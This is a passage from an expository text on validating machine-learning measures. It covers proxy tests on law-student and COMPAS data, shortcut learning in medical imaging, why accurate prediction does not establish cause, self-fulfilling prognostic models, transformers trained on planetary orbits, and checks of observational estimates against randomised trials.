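If a model doesn't pass, the result is inconclusive. The model may predict the wrong thing, or the data may include too few people to tell. The test limits the chance that a bad model passes, but not the chance that a good one doesn't. Coston advises collecting more data first and, if the model still doesn't pass, reconsidering the prediction task before trying to fix the model. Adjusting the model until it passes would defeat the purpose of the test.

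Coston applied the test to records of American law students. The first model used admission test scores and college grades to predict whether a student's first-year grades would be above the median. The permissible proxies were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. Of these three outcomes and gender, gender was the worst predicted for 45.7% of students and the best predicted for 2.4%, so the model passed the test for gender. It did not pass for race, which was the best predicted outcome for 91% of students.

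Another model used a training method meant to stop a second network from predicting a student's race. Its scores correlated only 0.10 with race, less than with any permissible proxy, but it did not pass either. Both models would have passed without the calibration step.

The race results need careful interpretation because 93% of the students in the data were white. Suppose a model gave every student a random score. After calibration, the predicted probability of being white would be about 93% for everyone, so the log loss for a white student would be $-\ln 0.93$, or 0.07. The loss for first-year grades would be $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. Race would therefore look better predicted than grades for 93% of students, even though the score contained no information about either. Coston intends calibration to remove the effect of such differences, but it only puts the score on the right scale for each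 outcome, and a lopsided outcome is still easier to guess.

The same data offer better evidence about race in the first model's AUROC, which does not depend on how common an outcome is. It was 0.89 for race, 0.76 for passing the bar, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.50 for gender, so that model does seem to track race more closely than success. For the model trained to hide race, the failure to pass is much weaker evidence. A fairer test would compare, across outcomes, how far the score improves on guessing the same probability for everyone.

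Coston also tested COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, on records from Broward County, Florida. The permissible proxy was re-arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS did not pass the test for either. It missed by a wide margin for age, but far fewer defendants were under 25 than were re-arrested, so the same problem with lopsided outcomes may have contributed. It narrowly missed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

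COMPAS might well have passed the test on race with a slightly larger sample. That would not have made it a valid measure of crime, because the test only compares proxies with each other and can't show that re-arrest is a good proxy for crime. A pass would have ruled out one particular failure, and only among defendants whom judges had released, because the data left out everyone who stayed in jail.

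### Embeddings as measures of social concepts

Social scientists often want to measure something for which nobody has recorded an outcome at all. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, examine how they use *embeddings*, the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar lists. A researcher might measure how far a new scientific paper's embedding is from those of earlier papers and call the distance "novelty". But embeddings also reflect topic, style and length. Even if one part of the embedding held the concept and the rest held everything else, the squared distance between two texts would be

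$$d^2 = d_{\text{concept}}^2 + d_{\text{rest}}^2$$

Suppose a paper with a new idea on a familiar subject differs from earlier work by 4 in the first term and 1 in the second, for a total of 5. A paper that applies an old idea to an unfamiliar subject differs by 1 and 16, for a total of 17, so it would get the higher novelty score.

Real embeddings don't separate concept from topic so neatly. Li and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, training on text alone cannot guarantee this separation. If the hidden factors behind a text follow a symmetrical bell-shaped distribution, a model with rotated factors, each mixing concept and topic, fits the texts equally well.

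One proposed protocol has three phases. Researchers first define the concept, list the other things that might affect the score, and collect examples that experts agree are high, low or borderline. They then choose a measure that reduces the unwanted influences, for example by replacing the names of people and organisations with placeholders. Finally, they publish the results of several checks, including convergent and discriminant validity and whether the measure adds anything to simpler ones.

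For the second phase, they suggest having a language model rewrite each text to remove its claims to novelty but keep its topic, then subtracting the rewritten text's score from the original's. This should cancel the effect of topic. But if the rewritten text is also shorter or blander, the difference will partly measure length or tone. Researchers could check for this by having the language model rewrite texts while keeping their claims to novelty, which should barely change the score.

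### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-rays

A *shortcut* is an input cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not part of the construct. During the pandemic, several research groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) built similar networks to find out what such networks had learned.

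The researchers put together two datasets of X-rays. The first took its positive cases from a collection of 408 X-rays, gathered from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and its negative cases from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital. The second came from the Valencia region of Spain, with positive cases from several hospitals and negative cases from a single hospital in a different period. Networks trained on either dataset did well on new images from the same dataset and poorly on images from the other. Those trained on the first lost half of their predictive performance on the second.

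DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks showed the same drop, so excessive complexity did not explain it. The Spanish COVID-19 patients had tested positive in a laboratory, but their X-rays did not always show signs of disease, which would make their cases harder to detect. But the drop remained when the researchers counted only the patients whose X-rays showed signs of COVID-19 according to a radiologist.

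X-rays carry a small marker showing the left or right side of the body, and its style differed between the sources. The researchers then swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, and the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image rose about a million-fold. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the picture, where they usually appeared in positive images, also raised the odds. Both edits changed the odds more than nearly all of 1,000 random patches of the same size did.

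The first dataset was close to the worst possible case. Every positive image came from one source and every negative image from another, so anything that differed between the sources predicted the disease perfectly. Xu, Zeng and Paisley (2026), in *Intervention, Not Shared Latents*, illustrate how much this can matter with a simulated task in which a model could rely on either the real cause of a sound or a misleading visual cue. They measured the model's error after breaking the link between the cause and the cue. The error was about 70 times larger when the link had been perfect in training than when 5% of the training examples had been exempt from it. A few exceptions can help less with real images, as the pathology evidence below shows.

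A shortcut in the training data can also be present in an external test set. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both of DeGrave and colleagues' datasets, so a network that used position would keep some of its accuracy when trained on one and tested on the other. Networks could also identify a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back, in images from hospitals not included in their training data. Hospitals in many countries tend to X-ray their sickest patients from the front, often in bed, so the beam's direction could predict illness almost anywhere. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of COVID-19 in the lungs.

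### Encoded cues and used cues

Finding a cue in a network's internal representation doesn't prove that the network's predictions depend on it. Suppose a network summarizes each image in two numbers, $z = (z_1, z_2)$, where $z_1$ reflects the disease and $z_2$ the scanner. If its final score is $w \cdot z$ with $w = (1, 0)$, a researcher could identify the scanner from $z_2$, but changing $z_2$ wouldn't affect the prediction.

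*Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) studied a network that recognises which part of a fetus an ultrasound image shows. A separate classifier could identify the scanner from the network's internal representation, with an AUROC of 0.91, but the weights it used were nearly at right angles to those the network used to recognise body parts. The researchers then removed images so that most pictures of each body part came from one scanner. In networks trained on the remaining images, the two sets of weights were more closely aligned, so the method can detect at least a deliberately planted shortcut.

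If the weights that best identify a scanner are at right angles to the weights that make the prediction, that is encouraging but not conclusive. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the representation may move in a different direction from the scanner weights, and that movement could still change the prediction.

Pathology has better evidence on both questions. Its *foundation models* are large networks trained on many images of tissue, which other developers build their own tools on. Kömen and colleagues tested 20 of them on tissue from 34 medical centres, using an index that compares how strongly a model groups images by biology with how strongly it groups them by medical centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the scores ran from 0.463 to 0.877 and that no model was fully robust. In an earlier study of ten models, classifiers could identify the medical centre from the output of all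 but one model, with 93–99% accuracy.

Zhang (2025), in *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, tried to remove this signal from breast cancer images from four hospitals. He added a small network to each foundation model and trained it to help one classifier recognise the cancer type while making a second classifier fail to recognise the hospital. For UNI, one of these models, the AUROC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.95 to 0.58. The AUROC for recognising the cancer type fell from 0.98 to 0.96, a change well within the variation between test runs.

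This shows that a model can make the diagnosis without most of the hospital signal, but not that the original model had been using it. Zhang's sample was balanced by disease and by hospital, so the hospital cue probably wouldn't have improved a classifier's diagnoses much. He also tested on the same four hospitals, so we don't know whether the change would help at a fifth. A newly trained classifier might also recover more of the hospital signal than the one the added network had learned to defeat.

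Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by making the cue useful in training and useless in the test. Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues did this in *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026), using six foundation models and four cancer datasets, each with images from two hospitals. They varied how strongly diagnosis correlated with hospital in the training data, from both hospitals supplying the same mix of diagnoses to each supplying only one diagnosis. They kept the number of training images and the balanced test set the same, so any loss of accuracy had to come from what the classifiers learned from that correlation.

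Accuracy fell as the link got stronger, and it fell substantially for most of the combinations tested. Two models, CONCH and KEEP, held up well on one of the breast cancer datasets even when the link was strong. So the hospital signal can affect a diagnosis, but how much depends on the model and the task, and a hospital has to test its own tool to find out.

### Four tests for a shortcut

**A good first test is a baseline model given only the suspected cue.** In *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025), a simple model that used only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-ray beam had an AUROC of 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.77 for an enlarged heart. A network that analyses the whole image and gets 0.78 for an enlarged heart therefore improves on this baseline by only 0.01.

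The cue can also be part of an image. Sourget and colleagues trained networks on Spanish chest X-rays with a black box over the lungs. They still reached AUROCs of at least 0.85 for fluid around the lungs and 0.74 for pneumonia. A radiology resident shown images with the lungs hidden, some by a box and some by a closer outline, found only 2 of 35 conditions. On X-rays from an American hospital, the AUROCs of the networks trained with the box fell to 0.58 and 0.52, so most of what they had learned was specific to the Spanish data.

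A baseline that predicts well from suspected cues alone shows that a shortcut is available, but the real model may not use it. Poor performance by the baseline rules out only the cues that the developers thought to include.

Balancing the test cases on other variables can show whether a model relies on them. In 2019, Badgeley and colleagues studied a network that detected hip fractures in X-rays with an AUROC of 0.78. When they rebuilt the test set so that patients with and without fractures were alike in traits such as age, the AUROC fell to 0.67. When they also balanced hospital variables, such as the scanner and whether a doctor had marked the scan as urgent, it fell to 0.52, barely better than chance.

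A network that could detect fractures should still have found them in the balanced set, even if balancing made the test harder. Doctors mark a scan as urgent when they suspect a fracture, so the patients without fractures in that set were those who most seemed to have one. The larger problem is that developers can balance only the variables someone recorded, and each extra variable leaves fewer patients to test on. If the sample gets too small, the test can miss a real difference.

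Developers can **edit the input** by removing or swapping the suspected cue and see whether the prediction changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the side markers. This directly tests whether the model relies on the cue, provided the edit changes nothing else that matters. Xu and colleagues changed the colours in videos given to a real model that generates matching sound. Its output changed a lot, but it was also sensitive to ordinary visual noise. Without the noise test as a control, they would have mistaken a generally fragile model for one that relied on colour.

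Image edits can also miss a shortcut inside the medically relevant region. Sourget and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma in photographs of the eye, where doctors examine the optic disc, the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The AUROC was 0.58 with the disc cut out and 0.78 with only the disc showing. These scores are about what one would expect from a network that relies on the right region.

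They then varied the size of the cut-out for one group of patients and not the other. For the network that saw only the disc, the smallest enlargement was enough to bring the AUROC to 1.0. The network seems to respond to the size of the disc, which is not a sign of glaucoma by itself. Doctors compare the disc with the hollow at its centre. Disc size varies between populations, so such a network could be less accurate for groups that are rare in its training data. The enlarged cut-outs also exposed a ring of retina that the network had never seen, however, so size may not be the whole explanation. (A map of the image regions that influenced the prediction would not have settled the matter, since it would highlight the disc in either case.)

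Xu and colleagues prove a more general limit for their simulated setting. If several cues each correlate perfectly with the true cause, a model trained to ignore some of them can still rely on the others. Tests have a similar limit, since a developer who edits the side marker does not learn whether the model relies on the patient's position.

**External validation** tests a model on data from places or times that played no part in building it. This can reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected, but it is still not routine. Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis*, reviewed 705 studies of medical imaging models and could confirm independent external validation in only 173.

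A model that performs well at a new site may still be using a shortcut that works at both sites, so it helps to choose a site where the cue doesn't predict the disease. If sick patients at the first hospital usually have X-rays in bed, a ward that X-rays everybody in bed would be a good place to test. A drop in performance isn't always caused by a shortcut. The new site may have milder cases or define the disease differently, which is why DeGrave and colleagues checked the labels before they attributed the drop to the model.

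### Deciding whether to remove the cue

A team that finds a cue affecting the predictions may want to remove its influence. Müller and Berens (2026) compared several ways to do this in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*. They got the best results by repeating under-represented combinations of disease and cue in the training data and also training the network to keep disease and cue in separate parts of its representation. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) reports that further training made every pathology model tested less sensitive to which medical centre an image came from, with comparatively small changes in how well the models separated tissue types.

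Removing differences between hospitals can also do harm. Carretero and colleagues tried a standard correction called ComBat, which estimates how each hospital shifts and stretches the data and then reverses it. It lowered their combined score for accuracy and robustness in 34 of 48 set-ups and raised it in the other 14. The largest loss was 8.5 percentage points and the largest gain 7.8. ComBat is supposed to preserve biological differences. But when one hospital treats more of one type of cancer, part of the difference between the hospitals is biological, and a correction can easily remove some of it.

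Some cues are informative for good medical reasons. Older people break their hips more often, and a doctor who orders an urgent scan has usually examined the patient. A model that sorts scans for a radiologist to read may reasonably use both facts if they remain as informative where the hospital uses it. Using them causes trouble if the hospital presents the output as a reading of the bone, because a radiologist who already knows that the patient is 85 and has had a fall would count the same evidence twice.

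## Why accurate prediction does not establish a cause

A model with sound labels and no shortcuts can still mislead someone who wants to know what a treatment does. That question is about intervention, the second rung of Pearl's ladder, and a held-out test provides evidence only about the first rung, association. A treatment's association with an outcome and its effect on that outcome can even have opposite signs, as in the following invented case.

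### A drug that seems to kill

A hospital has records on 1,000 patients with the same disease, half of them severe cases. Doctors gave a new drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

| | Got the drug | Of whom died | No drug | Of whom died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 120 (30%) | 100 | 40 (40%) |
| Mild | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All | 500 | 125 (25%) | 500 | 80 (16%) |

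Developers train a model to predict death from a single input, whether the patient got a certain drug. It predicts a 25% risk with the drug and 16% without. The model is perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that 25% of the patients with a predicted risk of 25% die, and it will stay calibrated as long as doctors prescribe in the same way. Both severely and mildly ill patients did better with the drug than without it. The predicted risk is higher with the drug because doctors gave it mainly to people who were likely to die anyway. A manager who mistook the difference between the two predictions for the drug's effect would ban a drug that was associated with better outcomes in both groups.

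Let $X$ be the drug, $Y$ death and $S$ severity. The model's prediction is an average over the patients who got the drug:

$$P(Y \mid X = x) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X = x, S = s)\, P(S = s \mid X = x)$$

Of those patients 80% were severe, which gives 0.30 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2, or 25%. The manager needs the death rate if the hospital gave the drug to everyone:

$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid do(X = x), S = s)\, P(S = s \mid do(X = x))$$

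Two facts about the hospital make it possible to work this out from the records. Severity came before the drug, so a new prescribing rule would not change how many patients are severe, and $P(S = s \mid do(X = x))$ is just $P(S = s)$. And among equally ill patients, doctors chose whom to treat for reasons that had nothing to do with their chances. Those who got the drug therefore died at the rate that anyone of the same severity would have, so $P(Y \mid do(X = x), S = s)$ equals $P(Y \mid X = x, S = s)$. Substituting both gives the *adjustment formula*:

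$$P(Y \mid do(X = x)) = \sum_s P(Y \mid X = x, S = s)\, P(S = s)$$

The formula uses the same death rates as the prediction but weights them by how common severe cases are among all patients. The overall death rate is then 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5, or 17.5%, with the drug and 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.10 × 0.5, or 25%, without it. Under the current practice, 205 of the 1,000 patients died. Giving everyone the drug would cut that to 175, while the manager's ban would raise it to 250. The formula requires some treated and some untreated patients at each level of severity, or one of the death rates will be missing.

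### Other explanations of the same records

Now suppose the hospital never recorded severity. Its records would show only that 125 of the 500 patients on the drug died, and 80 of the other 500. A second hospital could have the same figures for a different reason. Its doctors toss a coin to decide who gets the drug, and the drug raises the risk of death from 16% to 25%. A model trained at either hospital would make the same predictions and do equally well on held-out patients. But banning the drug would cause 45 more deaths per 1,000 patients at the first hospital and prevent 45 at the second.

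If nobody knows how the doctors chose who got the drug, the 500 patients who went without it might all have survived on it, or all died. The death rate could then be anywhere from 12.5% to 62.5% if everyone took the drug, and from 8% to 58% if nobody did. More records of the same kind would not narrow these ranges, just as they would not show whether the jailed defendants would have been re-arrested if released.

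Recording severity helps, but it isn't enough on its own. At a third hospital, doctors also toss a coin to decide who gets the drug. The next day, the staff record severe illness in 80% of the patients who took it and 20% of those who didn't, and the drug caused the difference. If the death rates within each group are the same as at the first hospital, the two hospitals' tables will match in every cell. But adjusting for severity at the third hospital would make a harmful drug appear to save lives, while the raw death rates of 25% with the drug and 16% without it would correctly show its effect. Since the tables are identical, a researcher would have to ask the staff when they recorded severity and how they decided whom to treat.

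### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that this is the normal situation. It describes a system by its *structural causal model*, in which a mechanism sets each variable's value from that variable's causes and some unobserved background factors. Intervening on a variable means replacing its mechanism with a fixed value. A complete description of the mechanisms is enough to answer every question on all three rungs of the ladder, but researchers usually have only data that the mechanisms produced.

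According to the *causal hierarchy theorem*, data from one rung almost never settle all the questions on a higher one. For almost any system, there is another that produces exactly the same observations but responds differently to some intervention. Likewise, the results of every possible experiment would almost never settle every counterfactual. Bareinboim and colleagues quote an older slogan for this idea, "no causes-in, no causes-out". "Almost" here means that the exceptions have measure zero, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half. For the step from observation to intervention, *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) finds no exceptions.

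A bigger model does not solve this problem. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) builds a type of neural network that can represent any structural causal model exactly, on all three rungs, but proves that training it on observational data does not guarantee correct predictions about interventions. Many settings of the network fit those data perfectly but predict different effects for the same intervention, and the training provides no way to select the right one. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) proves a version of this theorem for models that group detailed variables into coarse ones, so using coarser variables does not help either.

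The theorem covers only data with no assumptions added, so it does not rule out learning about causes without an experiment. If researchers can defend a diagram of which variables affect which, they can often work out an effect from observational data. This is called *identification*, which means showing that the data and the stated assumptions leave only one possible value for the effect. The adjustment formula is the simplest case, and Xia and colleagues give an algorithm that decides whether a diagram identifies an effect and, if so, estimates it. Even without a diagram, the data can rule out some answers. At the first hospital, for instance, the drug could not have brought the death rate below 12.5%.

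The data can also rule out some causal diagrams. *When Everyone Can Build a Model* (van Aalst, Ribeiro and Matuszyńska, 2026) describes algorithms that look for variables that are unrelated, or become unrelated after accounting for others, and discard the diagrams that don't fit. These algorithms assume that no two effects cancel out exactly, and they usually leave several possible diagrams. They would not help the three hospitals, where drug, severity and death are all related to each other whatever one accounts for.

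### Why feature weights are not effects

The weight a model gives the drug may differ from the drug's effect. At the first hospital, a linear regression of death on the drug gives the drug a weight of +9 percentage points. Adding severity as an input changes the weight to −7.5, which is the true average effect. The sign depends on which other inputs the developers include, and they cannot rely on better accuracy to choose those inputs.

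Van Aalst and colleagues show this with simulated data on a drug that lowers blood pressure. A regression on the dose and one well-chosen background variable recovered the true effect. A regression on every available variable fitted the data better, but in that regression higher doses went with higher blood pressure. The extra variables included a *collider*, a common effect of other variables. Adjusting for a collider creates a correlation between its causes even if they are unrelated, and here it created one between dose and blood pressure.

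Choosing the right inputs to estimate one effect in a model does not mean its other weights are effects too. In the hospital's regression with both inputs, the weight on severity is 27.5 points, which is the difference in risk of death between severe and mild patients on the same treatment. But severe patients get the drug more often, and the drug saves some of them. Overall, 32% of severe patients die, compared with 9% of mild ones. If the hospital could turn a severe case into a mild one, and doctors then prescribed as they do for mild cases, the patient's risk would fall by 23 points rather than 27.5.

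Importance scores are even worse measures of causal effects. One common kind measures how much worse a model predicts when someone shuffles a feature's values among the patients. If nurses put red wristbands on severe patients, wristband colour could have a high importance score in a model that doesn't include severity, though changing the wristbands would not save anyone. If every patient gets oxygen, its importance is zero because shuffling identical values changes nothing, even though some patients would die without it. The same gap between prediction and cause appears in a well-known pneumonia model, which rated asthma patients as low-risk because they had received more intensive care.

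Developers sometimes fit many models and take agreement among them as reassurance. Van Aalst and colleagues point out that models that agree may all share the same wrong assumption about what affects what. Disagreement is more informative, because if models that fit equally well disagree about an intervention, the data probably do not determine its effect.

### When prediction is enough

Many decisions don't need a causal model. Suppose someone must choose an action $a$ for a case with features $x$, and $u(a, y)$ is how good the result is if the outcome turns out to be $y$. The expected value of the action is

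$$\sum_y u(a, y)\, P(y \mid do(a), x)$$

If the action doesn't affect the outcome, $P(y \mid do(a), x)$ is the same as $P(y \mid x)$, and an ordinary prediction is enough. Hospital kitchen staff deciding how many meals to cook tomorrow need a forecast of the number of patients, and cooking more meals won't bring in more patients. The forecast still has to hold up on new data, which a held-out test can check. In contrast, *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) gives the example of a shop that cannot learn from sales data alone what would happen if it doubled a price, because customers would react to the new price.

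Prediction can also be enough for a treatment decision if the treatment's effect is already known from other evidence. If trials have shown that a drug cuts everyone's risk of death by a quarter, it lowers a 40% risk by 10 percentage points and an 8% risk by 2, so ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. But the model has to predict the risk *without* the drug, which records of treated patients may not show, as with the tutored schoolchildren. The ranking can also be wrong if the drug works differently in different patients.

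### Predictions that come true because people act on them

When a treatment is scarce or hard to bear, doctors sometimes give it to the patients with the best predicted outcomes. Scores for small cell lung cancer, for example, are meant to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment doctors expect to be futile. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) shows that such a model can harm patients while its measured performance holds steady or improves.

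Suppose a hospital has always treated everyone with a certain disease, and its patients fall into two equal groups:

| | Survival with treatment | Survival without |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40% | 10% |
| Group B | 60% | 60% |

A model trained on the hospital's records correctly predicts survival of 40% for group A and 60% for group B. The hospital then withholds treatment from anyone whose predicted survival is below 50%. Only group A benefited from treatment, so its survival falls to 10% and average survival falls from 50% to 35%.

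Suppose each group has 100 patients. Before the change, 100 patients survived, 60 of them from group B, and 100 died, 60 of them from group A. A random survivor outscores a random patient who died with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and ties with probability 0.48. Counting each tie as half, the AUROC is 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60. After the change, 60 of the 70 survivors are from group B and 90 of the 130 patients who died are from group A, so the same calculation gives about 0.77. The AUROC rose even though 30 more patients died, so a team that monitored only the AUROC would see an improvement.

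Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what a change in AUROC means in a simplified setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that treated either everyone or no one before it began using the model.

| Who gets treated under the model | Treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
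| Patients likely to have a good outcome | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |

The top row of the table applies to many warning systems. If doctors act on a warning and save the patient, the warning counts as a false alarm, so a model that helps people can appear to be getting worse. Few hospitals treat everyone or no one, so the table is unsuitable for judging a real deployment, but it shows that the AUROC alone isn't enough to tell whether a deployment helped. Simulations also produced harmful models with a rising AUROC under ordinary conditions, without extreme treatment effects.

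Checking calibration would have caught the problem in the example, because the model predicted 40% survival for group A and only 10% survived. But people often respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data. The retrained model would predict 10% for group A, so it would be perfectly calibrated, and the hospital would go on withholding the treatment.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has changed nothing. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability of the outcome for patients with feature $x$, $P_0$ the probabilities before deployment and $P_f$ those after. Good calibration at both times means that

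$$f(x) = P_0(Y = 1 \mid x) \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) = P_f(Y = 1 \mid x)$$

so the two probabilities must be equal, and every group has the same outcomes as it had without the model. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that such a model is useless for making decisions. That is right if the aim was to improve the outcome being predicted, but there can be other aims. If the hospital had used the same predictions the other way round and treated only group A, survival would have stayed at 40% and 60%. The model would have stayed calibrated, and half the patients would have avoided a treatment that did nothing for them.

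### Orbits and the law of gravity

These examples use tiny models, so they leave open whether a large model that predicts long sequences almost perfectly has discovered the mechanism behind them. Planetary motion is a natural test because people have predicted it both with and without knowing the mechanism. Kepler could predict a planet's position from its elliptical orbit. Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of force, which also applied to problems that Kepler's geometry could not handle.

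Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, simulated 10 million sequences of planets moving around stars. They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, and its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position.

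The researchers then trained the network further, on a small number of examples, to predict the gravitational force on a planet. This should have been easy if the network had learned Newton's mechanics, since the force depends only on the two masses and the distance between them, but its predictions were poor. In a larger version of the experiment, they took the network's force predictions for five samples of solar systems and used software to search for a formula that fit each sample. The software found five different formulas, all wrong, and three of them did not include distance. It found Newton's law every time when it was given predictions from a simple method that had access to the true masses and positions.

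Networks trained on the board game Othello behaved similarly. When researchers trained one to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal next moves as the correct one. It had apparently kept little more than it needed to predict the next move.

Two replies appeared in February 2026. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute Vafa and colleagues' result to the design of the network. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which bins were adjacent. It still had not learned this well by the end of training, and without accurate positions it could hardly compute distances. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, added noise during training to make the predictions more stable,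 and varied how many past positions the network could use.

The network that saw only the last two positions encoded the force almost perfectly in its internal values ($R^2$ of about 0.999). The network that saw 100 positions encoded the force less well (about 0.9) but encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly. It also made better predictions, so someone choosing between the two on accuracy would have picked the network that encoded Kepler's ellipse over the one that better encoded Newton's force.

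The force result is less surprising than it sounds. For a short time step $\Delta t$, and with $F$ as the force per unit of mass, the next position is roughly

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} + F\,\Delta t^2$$

so a network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute something close to the force. The strength of the star's gravity was also the same in all the simulated orbits, so the network had no chance to learn how force depends on mass.

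Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue instead in *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) that the further training destroyed the knowledge it was supposed to reveal. They left the network unchanged and fitted a linear formula to estimate the force from its internal values. In new conditions, the formula's output had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force, compared with 0.05 for a network after the further training. A linear formula fitted to the raw positions reached 0.45. They traced the damage to the narrow data used in the further training, where every star had the same mass.

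That explains only part of the original result. The experiment that produced the five wrong formulas used thousands of solar systems with varied masses. The equation that Internò and colleagues recovered is also only approximate, with an inverse-square term plus a remainder that depends on distance and mass. Vafa and colleagues had already objected to this kind of test because a quantity readable from a network's internal values may not affect its output, as with the scanner cue in the ultrasound network.

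The three studies measured somewhat different things: whether a network applies the law to a new task, whether another design learns to compute the force, and whether someone can extract the force from a network's internal values. The disagreement is partly about which of these counts as "knowing the law". A more direct test would be an intervention, such as doubling the star's mass halfway through the planet's orbit. Kepler's ellipse and Newton's law give the same path for an undisturbed planet, but they would give different paths after that change.

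Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force task to three language models of the time, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model got a planet's coordinates at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them, but wasn't told that these ten values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other moments were poor. Newer models may well do better, and a trial on five solar systems is too small to show much.

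### Language models and population statistics

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) found that language models did poorly overall at association, despite being trained on so much text about the world. They compared the models' answers with survey figures from ten large datasets on the American population, covering subjects such as health, income, education and crime. They asked questions such as whether a person aged 16 had ever used marijuana, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. Where they could see the probabilities that a model gave to each answer, they used those. Otherwise, they repeated the question many times and counted the answers.

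This way of asking may not measure whether a model has the right information. If 20% of people in a group have done something, a model that has the right figure might still answer "no" every time, because "no" is the best guess about any one person. It would then score badly despite having the right figure. The benchmark also includes a second way of asking, so the result may not depend entirely on this one. Still, it is safer to conclude that the models' answers did not match the population than that the models lacked the information.

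Plečko and colleagues also conclude that causal assumptions are not enough without the right observational data, so a model that has the associations wrong is not guaranteed to answer questions about interventions correctly. In the drug example, if a language model gave all four death rates correctly but took 80% of patients to be severe cases, when the true figure is 50%, the adjustment formula would give death rates of 25% with the drug and 34% without, instead of the true 17.5% and 25%. The drug would still appear to help, but both rates would be much too high.

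The answers can still be correct without a guarantee. A language model's training text includes reports of randomised trials, and a model can correctly repeat a trial's result even if it cannot predict how common the disease studied is.

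## Check causal claims against experiments

A developer can score a prediction of death by waiting to see who dies. Nobody can score a prediction of a drug's effect on one patient that way, because the patient either takes the drug or doesn't. Statisticians give patient $i$ two *potential outcomes*, $Y_i(1)$ with the treatment and $Y_i(0)$ without it, and define the effect as $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. If $W_i$ is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, the records contain

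$$Y_i = W_i Y_i(1) + (1 - W_i) Y_i(0)$$

which is only ever one of the two. A test set of 1,000 patients therefore holds 1,000 outcomes and no effects.

Average effects are easier to estimate. The average effect on the people who got the treatment is their average outcome minus the average outcome they would have had without it. The hospital can calculate the first average from its records, but not the second, which is the death rate treated patients would have had without the drug. Methods such as the adjustment formula estimate it from untreated patients with the same recorded features. This works under *unconfoundedness*, the assumption that among people with the same recorded features, whether someone got the treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared without it. Researchers can't confirm this assumption from the records alone, so they have to look for evidence elsewhere.

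### Randomised trials

In a randomised trial, a lottery decides who gets the treatment, so the control group shows how the treated group would have fared without it. Researchers can use the trial's result to check a method for estimating effects from non-randomised data. They keep the trial's treated group, replace its control group with people from ordinary records, and see whether the method gives the same result as the trial.

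In 1986, the economist Robert LaLonde checked regression estimates against a trial of an American programme that gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects. Among the 722 men in his sample, the trial showed that training raised 1978 earnings by about $886. LaLonde then replaced the 425 men in the control group with men from two national surveys and applied the regression methods of the day. Many of his estimates were large and negative, as if the training had lowered earnings (Imbens and Xu, 2024, *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*). How well a regression fitted the data was little help in choosing one that agreed with the trial.

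In 1975, before the training, the surveyed men earned about $14,000 on average in one survey and $19,000 in the other, compared with $3,000 for the men in the trial. In 1999 Dehejia and Wahba reported much better results by using *propensity scores*, which estimate each person's chance of being in the treated group from their recorded features. They discarded surveyed men who looked unlike any trainee, and they used only the 185 trainees whose 1974 earnings were also on record. Their estimates came close to the trial's estimate for this smaller group, which was $1,794.

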